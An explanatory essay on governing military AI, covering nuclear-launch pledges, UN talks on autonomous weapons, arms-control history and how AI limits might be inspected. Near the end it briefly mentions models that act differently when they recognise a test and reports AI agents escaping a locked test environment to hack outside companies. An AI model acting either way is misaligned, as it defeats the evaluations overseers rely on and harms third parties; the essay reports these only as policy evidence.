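Supporters of ethical rules want governments to decide before a crisis what their armed forces may leave to a machine. So far, few of the rules written for military AI are legally binding, and most binding AI laws exempt military use.

### Human control of nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting. The presidents did not sign an agreement, define "control" or set up a way to verify compliance.

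A month later the US Congress wrote a similar principle into section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Congress declared it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or weaken safeguards in the weapons or in the checks that an order is genuine. The section contains no penalty. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treated this as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on, but the Lima statement is about making the decision, while section 1638 is about carrying it out.

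Neither text keeps AI out of the information a president receives. In a part of the section that expresses only its opinion, Congress even welcomed AI in early-warning networks. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the section, presents this as a strength, since AI can improve warning while a human gives the final authorisation. Britain, France and the United States had gone further in 2022, promising to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Read strictly, "informing" would cover warnings and advice too.

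Russia is a harder case because it inherited a partly automatic system from the Soviet Union. Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, was built to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, although officers in a bunker still had to act. Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that one of the system's veterans thought it made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning looked doubtful. A strict ban on automation might remove that reassurance.

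In December 2025 most of the world's governments endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found it unsurprising that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Three of the governments that voted no had already made much the same promise. Those three may have objected mainly to the resolution's premise that they should eventually give up their weapons.

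Countries without nuclear weapons have kept pressing those that have them, with little visible effect. On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons asked the nuclear-armed states to keep theirs under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

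Keeping these promises would rule out Musk's second scenario, in which an AI starts the war. But AI Frontiers makes a good case that no government wants to hand over that decision anyway, so the promises require little change and probably prevent little. They may be most useful for reassuring a rival who suspects otherwise. Kimball calls a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because nuclear states have not agreed on definitions and nobody is accountable for breaking the rule. He suggests technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would stop AI systems from taking steps that lead towards nuclear use. He also wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That would do more against false alarms than any rule about AI, because officers would have more time to find the mistake.

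The launch promises also don't cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons using targeting plans made by AI could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke a nuclear response. He writes that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" (ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026)). It worries that users will probably not know whom or what the weapons will hit, or when and where. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons, but the general laws of war apply, so an attacker must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm.

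Governments have discussed new rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The group was supposed to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument. Its draft would require "context appropriate human judgment and control", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. An officer who approves every target would meet that standard, but so might one who sets an area and a time limit and lets the weapon choose the targets.

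Even requiring a human to approve every target may provide little protection. Tiziana Catarci, an Italian AI researcher, pointed out at a peace meeting in Assisi that an operator can approve a machine's recommendation without understanding it or being able to challenge it (Asagiri (2026), in *From Nuclear Weapons to Artificial Intelligence, a New Test of Humanity’s Restraint*). Suppose a system recommends 1,000 attacks, 50 of them mistaken. An officer with time to investigate might miss 5 of the mistakes, while one with a few seconds for each recommendation might miss 40. Both officers would satisfy a rule that a human must approve each attack.

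Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the prospects looked fairly good. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described a draft mandate from the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer that set aside 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and called for a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a year sooner.

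The conference takes decisions by consensus, so any one country could block the mandate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened over the last night. Supporters first gave up the word "protocol" in favour of an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law, regards the result as a defeat.

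Governments will decide whether the text should be binding only in 2028, after the drafting. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposing them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). China has said for years that it favours a ban, but its definition is so narrow that the ban would cover only weapons that, among other things, are impossible to switch off, which few commanders would want.

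The outcome still improves slightly on the old mandate, because the experts must now write an instrument, not just its elements. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". Farge notes that some observers and former officers think willing countries should be ready to negotiate elsewhere. These countries could write a strong treaty quickly, but probably without the countries most likely to fight a world war.

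### Summits, and an exemption in European law

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of the United States and China. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including both, endorsed a general call to action. At Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 endorsed its 20 non-binding principles. These include human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and thorough testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the 35, but the United States and China were not.

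The American position has changed at the UN as well. In December 2024 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI (UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* gives its history). In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed the next one, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5 (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

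The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is legally binding, and companies that break it can be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. The member states insisted on this because the EU's treaties make national security their own responsibility. The exemption ends if a police force later adopts a military system. The act also requires labels on deepfakes, which might prevent some misunderstandings but would not stop a government from forging evidence against an enemy.

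### Limits set by armies and companies

The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in February 2020. They say its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means staff understand how a system works and how its makers developed it. "Governable" means they can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. A separate directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, although some need approval from senior officials. A defence secretary can rewrite these rules without asking Congress.

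In the "AI-first" strategy of January 2026, Hegseth put speed ahead of caution. He wanted the armed forces to be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their release. That is very little time to learn how a model fails, which commanders need to know before they can judge its advice. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid uses the law allows.

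The contract clause led to a dispute with Anthropic, which was already supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon. The company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to choose targets alone. The Pentagon replied that the armed forces, acting within the law, should decide how to use what they buy. In late February 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. A federal court in California ruled that one such designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the appeals court's ruling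 still stood.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers. The managers, however, know more than most generals about how their models go wrong. Still, a company's limit is a weak protection against war, because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier and the limit has no effect on Chinese or Russian forces.

### Humane wars and unlikely wars

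Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that arms control could make war less likely, less violent if it came, or cheaper to prepare for. Discussions of AI ethics often conflate making war less likely with making it less violent. An automatic missile battery that fires only at warships complies with the laws of war, but it could still turn a near-collision into a battle.

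The table sorts the rules by the route to war each might interrupt.

| Rule | Legal force | Route to war it might interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | Political statement by two presidents | A machine starting a nuclear war |
| Section 1638 | American law, without penalties | The same, and false launch orders |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | None until 2028 at the earliest | Accidental attacks, and weapons that escalate against each other |
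| Summit principles, 2026 | Voluntary, with no great power signing | Accidents and bad advice, through testing and training |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but not on armed forces | Hardly any |
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Internal policy | Accidents and bad advice |
| Anthropic's two limits | Contract terms | Accidents with autonomous weapons; none for the limit on surveillance |

No rule in the table would stop a government from attacking a rival whose growing power it feared, or from starting a conflict abroad to distract its voters. Such a government would be choosing war deliberately and could fight it with humans in control of every weapon.

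Rules that only make war more humane could even make it slightly more likely, because when war is less destructive, there are fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The historian Samuel Moyn argued in *Humane* (2021) that more humane methods of fighting helped Americans tolerate endless wars.

The First World War suggests that rules meant to save lives can also keep a war from spreading. To protect sailors, the customary rules of naval war required a warship to stop a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned those rules in February 1917 by ordering its submarines to sink ships on sight around Britain, and the United States entered the war two months later. If Germany had kept to the rules, the United States might have stayed out.

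### The Hague bans and the naval treaties

In 1899 Tsar Nicholas II invited governments to The Hague to discuss limiting armaments, partly because Russia could not afford to match Austria-Hungary's new artillery. They agreed on no general limits but banned three weapons. The ban on dropping explosives from balloons lasted five years. Several major powers did not renew it, and in 1911 Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya. The ban on expanding bullets has largely held between regular armies, which lose little by using other ammunition.

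The third ban covered projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915 and argued that the ban did not apply because it had fired no projectiles. Other armies soon used gas as well. It is even harder to write rules on AI that armies can't evade through the wording. For example, an army could technically meet a requirement for human approval by adding a button for an operator to press.

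The naval treaties between the world wars did more. At Washington in 1922, Britain and the United States accepted equal limits on battleships, and Japan accepted three fifths of the tonnage allowed to each. The three countries scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built, and the limits on battleships held for about 14 years. All three governments wanted to save money, and battleships are hard to hide. Competition moved to cruisers, which the first treaty limited in size but not in number. Japan wanted equality, announced in 1934 that it would leave, and was no longer bound by the limits after the end of 1936.

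These treaties probably delayed a naval race in the Pacific, but they did not prevent the war there. The end of the limits created a motive for attacking early. After the United States began a huge building programme in 1940, Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of the American one in late 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944. This is another case of the commitment problem, in which a limit that expires while one side can build much faster may tempt the slower side to fight at once. A treaty that slowed the race for advanced AI for a few years and then lapsed could have the same effect.

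### Chemical weapons, landmines and nuclear arms

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. Italy had ratified it but still used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. Germany and Britain held large stocks during the Second World War but did not use them on each other's armies, mainly because each expected retaliation. Iraq, also a party, used gas against Iran in the 1980s, when Iran could do little in return and other governments hardly protested.

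The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use and provides for inspections. Almost every country has joined, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. Syria broke the convention repeatedly after joining in 2013. Still, the convention has done well, partly because gas is of little use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, so great powers had little desire to keep it.

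Willing countries wrote the 1997 landmine treaty outside the UN's consensus talks, and some people now recommend the same route for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Yet members destroyed more than 50 million mines, and legal trade in mines almost ended. Recorded casualties from mines and similar explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, before rising above 6,000 in 2024. The treaty's weakness is that members may leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to do so in 2025 because they think mines would help stop a Russian invasion.

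American and Soviet limits on nuclear arms covered weapons that both sides valued highly. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and the American total roughly doubled within a decade. Later treaties limited warheads too. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles eliminated 2,692 of them, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The limits held while both governments thought them useful. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and the medium-range treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating on the latter. New START has now expired, and Asagiri notes that the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement.

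*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) looked for patterns in a long list of attempts to limit weapons. Limits tend to last when a weapon seems horrible but offers little military advantage, when the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, and when countries can verify that others comply. AI fits most of these conditions poorly. It is useful for almost everything an army does, and the difference between an assisted weapon and an autonomous one may be a line of code. A ban on automated nuclear launch fits much better because the line is clear and hardly anyone wants to cross it, although outsiders could not easily verify compliance.

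### Whether limits on weapons prevent wars

Most research on these treaties measures weapons or casualties. The closest evidence on how wars start comes from studies of arms races. Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. If arms races caused that difference, preventing them would prevent many wars.

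The result did not hold up in that form. Wallace had counted the two world wars as many separate disputes between pairs of countries, which gave great weight to a few arms races before 1914 and 1939. Diehl (1983) counted each war once, measured arms races differently and found hardly any connection. Sample (1997) found that rapid build-ups on both sides did make disputes more likely to escalate, but her further work found no such effect after 1945, perhaps because of nuclear weapons. Governments also arm because they expect to fight, so a build-up can be a sign of coming war without causing it.

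Arms treaties are as hard to judge as talks, because governments usually sign them when relations are already improving, as in 1922, 1972 and 1987. Great-power wars are also too rare for a convincing comparison, so there is no good statistical evidence on whether arms limits have prevented any. The argument for arms limits rests on how they could work, for example by removing a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

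Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants without the Sword*, studied twentieth-century wars between states and found no evidence that countries that had signed the treaties protecting civilians deliberately killed fewer civilians than countries that had not.

### Do rules bind only the scrupulous?

Hegseth's strategy reflects an old objection that rules restrain only the countries that take them seriously. Biological weapons are the best example. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 and signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly built the largest programme in history. If the United States limited its military AI and China only pretended to, the balance of power would shift towards China.

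Reciprocity can give even a selfish government a reason to keep a rule. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year when both keep a rule and 2 when neither does, while a country that cheats alone gains 4. If both keep the rule for ten years, each gains 30 points. A country that cheats gains 24 if its rival discovers this after two years and then cheats too (2 × 4 + 8 × 2), but 32 if the cheating stays hidden for six years (6 × 4 + 4 × 2). In this example, a selfish government should keep the rule if it expects its rival to notice cheating within five years. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer than that, and forbidden software might too.

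Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found that opponents in twentieth-century wars reciprocated each other's conduct, and did so more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was best on chemical weapons, where violations are easy to see and commanders decide on them centrally, and worst on the treatment of civilians, where any soldier can break the rules. A rule on nuclear launch resembles the chemical weapons case, while a rule on how carefully thousands of officers check an AI's recommendations is closer to the treatment of civilians.

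Some rules are also worth keeping whatever the other side does. An army gains nothing from a weapon it cannot switch off or a report whose source it cannot trace, and the false alarm over the Chinese ship would have been just as dangerous to the United States if China had no rules. The objection is strongest against limits that reduce military strength, such as keeping a human involved in the use of weapons that defend against very fast attacks. The United States, Russia and Israel are resisting binding rules on such weapons.

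## Openness about AI, and inspection

A government that distrusts its rival will accept a limit on AI only if it expects to detect cheating in time to respond. Advocates of openness hope to make such detection possible, but a government can be open about several things, and openness about each would help prevent a different kind of war.

### What a government can reveal

Openness about *capabilities* means showing how much computing power a country has and what its AI can do. It could prevent a war in which both sides overestimate their chances of winning, but it can also calm one side while alarming the other. In 1961, American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, which ended years of American fear about a "missile gap". When an American official announced the finding that October, Soviet leaders knew their bluff had failed. Many historians count this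 among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year. Accurate figures can also give a declining state more reason to start a preventive war.

Openness about *intentions and doctrine* means publishing, for instance, the rules for when a weapon may fire without a human order. It addresses the security dilemma, because a rival that knows a system is defensive has less reason to prepare for an attack. A government planning an attack could publish the same document, so rivals will find a doctrine more convincing if it would be slow and expensive to reverse.

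Openness about *incidents* addresses accidents and false alarms. The United States and China agreed on a channel for this purpose in September 2026. Openness about *compliance* with an agreement addresses the commitment problem, because a country can credibly promise not to build something if its rival would soon see it break the promise.

### How inspection can make a deal impossible

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could usually negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save much of the money, so their failure to do so is as puzzling as war. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but refuse because the inspectors would also see things that help an enemy.

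Suppose country B promises not to build a certain AI weapon, and country A inspects B to check. Compared with keeping the promise, B gains 30 if it cheats successfully and loses 20 if A catches it. If inspection has a chance q of exposing cheating, B expects to gain 30 × (1 − q) − 20 × q = 30 − 50q by cheating. B therefore keeps its promise only if q is at least 60 per cent.

Closer inspection also shows A more of B's weaknesses. Suppose A could use what it learns to gain 20q in a surprise attack, and the agreement is worth 10 to A. A will keep the agreement only if q is no more than 50 per cent. But B has to face a risk, q, of at least 60 per cent, so no level of inspection satisfies both conditions.

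| Chance of exposing cheating | B's expected gain from cheating | A's gain from using what it learns | Who breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 8 | B |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | B |
| 55% | 2.5 | 11 | Both |
| 60% | 0 | 12 | A |
| 80% | −10 | 16 | A |

If inspectors' methods revealed half as much, A could gain only 10q from an attack, which is never more than the agreement is worth. Any inspection level of 60 per cent or more would then work.

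In Coe and Vaynman's more general model, two rivals could always reach a deal if inspection revealed only cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, A would immediately see B start to arm and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Neither side would be militarily worse off for having signed, and both would save money for as long as the deal lasted.

An agreement needs more inspection when cheating works quickly or greatly changes the balance of power. For example, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters far more when nobody is supposed to have any. Secret progress in AI might be both fast and decisive, which suggests that an agreement on AI would need very thorough inspection.

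### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, so he had good reason to think that inspectors might help to kill him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had the weapons.

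Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspection of Iraq would have satisfied the United States and prevented the 2003 war. That is hard to know, because Iraq planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and American leaders also had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. But the case shows that a country may refuse inspection even when it has no forbidden weapons to hide. A government that kept foreigners out of its AI laboratories might likewise be protecting something other than a secret weapon.

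Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Spies and journalists could see a battleship under construction for years, so nobody needed inspectors. But civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and France would accept limits on air and land forces only with inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how little Britain had, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

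The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is the most encouraging example. American negotiators first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, but later realised that they could not let Soviet inspectors into their own most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks they proposed access to only one production site, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to avoid embarrassment. Better equipment and less worry about the risk of inspections together made the deal possible.

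Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Fear of inspection does not explain all of that arming, since some rivals would have kept arming anyway. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be willing to make a deal before it is worth working out how to check one.

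### Technologies with civilian twins

Some technologies are much harder to inspect than others because civilians use them too. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two features. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. The other is how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

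| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version looks different** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements, mostly checked from a distance |
| **Military version looks the same** | Nuclear fuel plants: agreements with intrusive inspections | Satellites, drones and cyber weapons: hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone" for arms control. The only agreement they found there is the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no reliable way to catch cheats. Anti-satellite weapons, for example, are hard to limit because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. By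 1984 the Reagan administration thought that inspecting satellites closely enough to verify a ban would expose too many military and commercial secrets.

The classification is partly a matter of judgement, and Vaynman and Volpe made it knowing which negotiations had failed. It can also change. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same launch sites and looked much alike. Both countries then moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed on open pads. American analysts could soon tell them apart, and negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

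### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe put AI firmly in the dead zone in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army. To find out what a model is used for, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. An inspector who saw all that could copy the model or learn how to defeat the weapons that depend on it.

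They therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. The agency's inspectors learn a lot about reactors but little about a country's military or banks, whereas an AI inspector might learn about both.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on what an agreement limits. An agreement on the use of AI faces all these difficulties, but one on the largest computing projects might not, because those need huge buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips that few companies can make. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that such bottlenecks would hold, since the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls. But DeepSeek's success mainly shows that a country can do well with less computing power, not that it could hide a very large data centre.

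If a limit covered all large projects, civilian as well as military, inspectors would also not have to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the 1920s, when governments could have made armoured forces easy to limit by banning every motor vehicle, though the harm to civilians would have been out of all proportion. Slowing all advanced AI would delay medicines and other benefits as well as weapons, so governments would accept it only if they thought the danger was very great.

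Vaynman and Volpe prefer to make military AI easier to recognise. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and allow regular audits. Countries that wanted to buy military AI from members would have to follow the same rules. Companies might join to avoid losing customers, just as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when they faced losses of up to $600 million a year outside it.

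Watermarks that identify military systems would help honest governments more than they would expose dishonest ones. A cheat would leave the mark out, so an unmarked system could still be military. Vaynman and Volpe accept that their plan works only if cheating brings a small or short-lived advantage, and they assume that no country will gain a decisive lead by reaching AGI first. The cartel would therefore be least useful in a race for superintelligence, where the fear of preventive war is greatest.

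### Whether openness has calmed rivals

The political scientist Dan Lindley studied the question most directly in *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), drawing on the meetings of the European powers after 1814 and UN peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. He found that outside information helped most where the two sides knew little about each other and rumours spread easily, and less where each side already had good intelligence. The European meetings sometimes settled disputes by letting governments make clearer threats, rather than by building trust in the usual sense.

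UN staff in Namibia once disproved false intelligence similar to what AI might produce. In November 1989, days before the election that led to Namibia's independence, South Africa's foreign minister announced that intercepted UN messages showed guerrillas gathering in Angola to invade. UN staff on the ground quickly established that this was false, and South Africa admitted that the messages were fake. The staff could check the claim because troops are visible, but inspectors would find it much harder to disprove a forged report about a secret AI project.

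Great powers have tried openness on a larger scale in Europe. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. Governments signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and 34 countries flew more than 1,500 unarmed missions over one another under it. The treaty limited how sharp the pictures could be. Officers from the host country travelled on board, and every member could buy the photographs. American satellites took better pictures, so the treaty was most useful for giving pictures to smaller countries without satellites and for giving governments pictures they could discuss in public.

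The treaty did not survive the decline in relations. The United States left in 2020, complaining that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left the next year. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, this and other abandoned treaties had made competition between East and West more stable and predictable.

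Under the Vienna Document, which European and North American governments adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, members exchange figures on their armies each year, announce exercises of 9,000 troops or more six weeks ahead, and invite observers to those of 13,000 or more. Russia learned to avoid these requirements. It called surprise exercises, which need no advance notice, and declared 12,700 troops for a large exercise with Belarus in 2017, just below the threshold for inviting observers. Several Western governments believed the true number was far higher.

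The document worked poorly when members used it in crises. In March 2014, armed men turned back unarmed observers who tried to enter Crimea at Ukraine's invitation. In February 2022, Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the troops near its border, and Russia did not answer. Its silence was informative, but it came less than two weeks before the invasion, and satellites had already shown the troops. Openness could not reassure Ukraine, because Russia intended to attack.

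Openness can also make a crisis worse. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord examined how open political systems affected international crises. An open country produces so many statements that a suspicious rival can pick the ones that confirm its fears, and the press tends to give the most space to the most aggressive ones. Publicity can also spoil quiet attempts at compromise. India's experience fits this argument. From 1959, Jawaharlal Nehru's government published its correspondence with China about their disputed border. Parliament and the newspapers became angrier, concessions became harder to make, and the two countries fought in 1962.

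Most of Finel and Lord's evidence is about open societies rather than inspections, so it does not count against giving a rival's inspectors private access. It is a reason to be wary of making everything public during a crisis. A government that published every suspected AI intrusion as it happened might no longer be able to accept a private explanation.

This record does not support waiting for friendly relations before trying inspection. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. But measures offer little protection from a government that has decided to attack if it can avoid them through an exemption or refuse them at the decisive moment.

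### What inspectors could check in AI

A government could find out where advanced chips are by making each one answer a coded message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. In December 2025 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, said it had built software, which customers could choose to install, for estimating a chip's location. No international agreement requires such checks. They would miss older chips, chips without the software and customers who rent computing power from another country.

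Satellite images can show a data centre's large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, a site that draws 100 megawatts can run roughly 50,000 to 67,000 chips. Researchers already make such estimates from satellite pictures and building permits, so this check is more developed than any other, and it needs no permission from the country being observed. It cannot show what the computers are doing, and it might miss underground sites or many small ones.

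Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check whether the owner had described it honestly. If 1 per cent of a country's chips were working on a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

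This is still a research design, and rival governments have not tried it on each other. The European Union already requires companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but that rule relies largely on the companies' own figures and exempts military systems. Sampling would also fail if a country kept some chips off the list. A limit on training would miss better algorithms, stolen models, and improvements made after the main training ends.

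*Outside tests.* Outside experts can test a model by trying to make it break into a network, help with a biological weapon or deceive its users. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some companies' models before release since 2024. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have nearly the same access as employees. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are poor at ruling one out, because a better question might bring it out. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and a government could submit a harmless model while keeping a stronger one secret.

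*Incident reports.* California has required developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Some companies also publish reports of their accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Such reports help others avoid the same mistake, but they would miss accidents nobody noticed and probably most of those in military laboratories. A 15-day deadline is also far too long during a crisis between nuclear powers.

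These checks would work better together. A country might hide a training run from chip inspectors but not the power station it needed. If countries agreed to limit very large projects, satellites and chip records might expose enough cheating without revealing much else, as the sensor at the missile factory did. No available check comes close to doing that for rules on how an army uses an existing model.

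### Calls to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked governments to develop such tools in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They feared that AI that automates AI research could advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. They said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown.

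Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the employees' one request, that the American government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. The employees did not ask anyone to stop. The Decoder described the request as a call for brakes that could be used if needed, and noted that the signers disagreed with one another. The request's vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it left open who would decide when to brake and on what evidence.

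Some American state lawmakers wanted companies to act sooner. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to coordinate their pace until safety work caught up.

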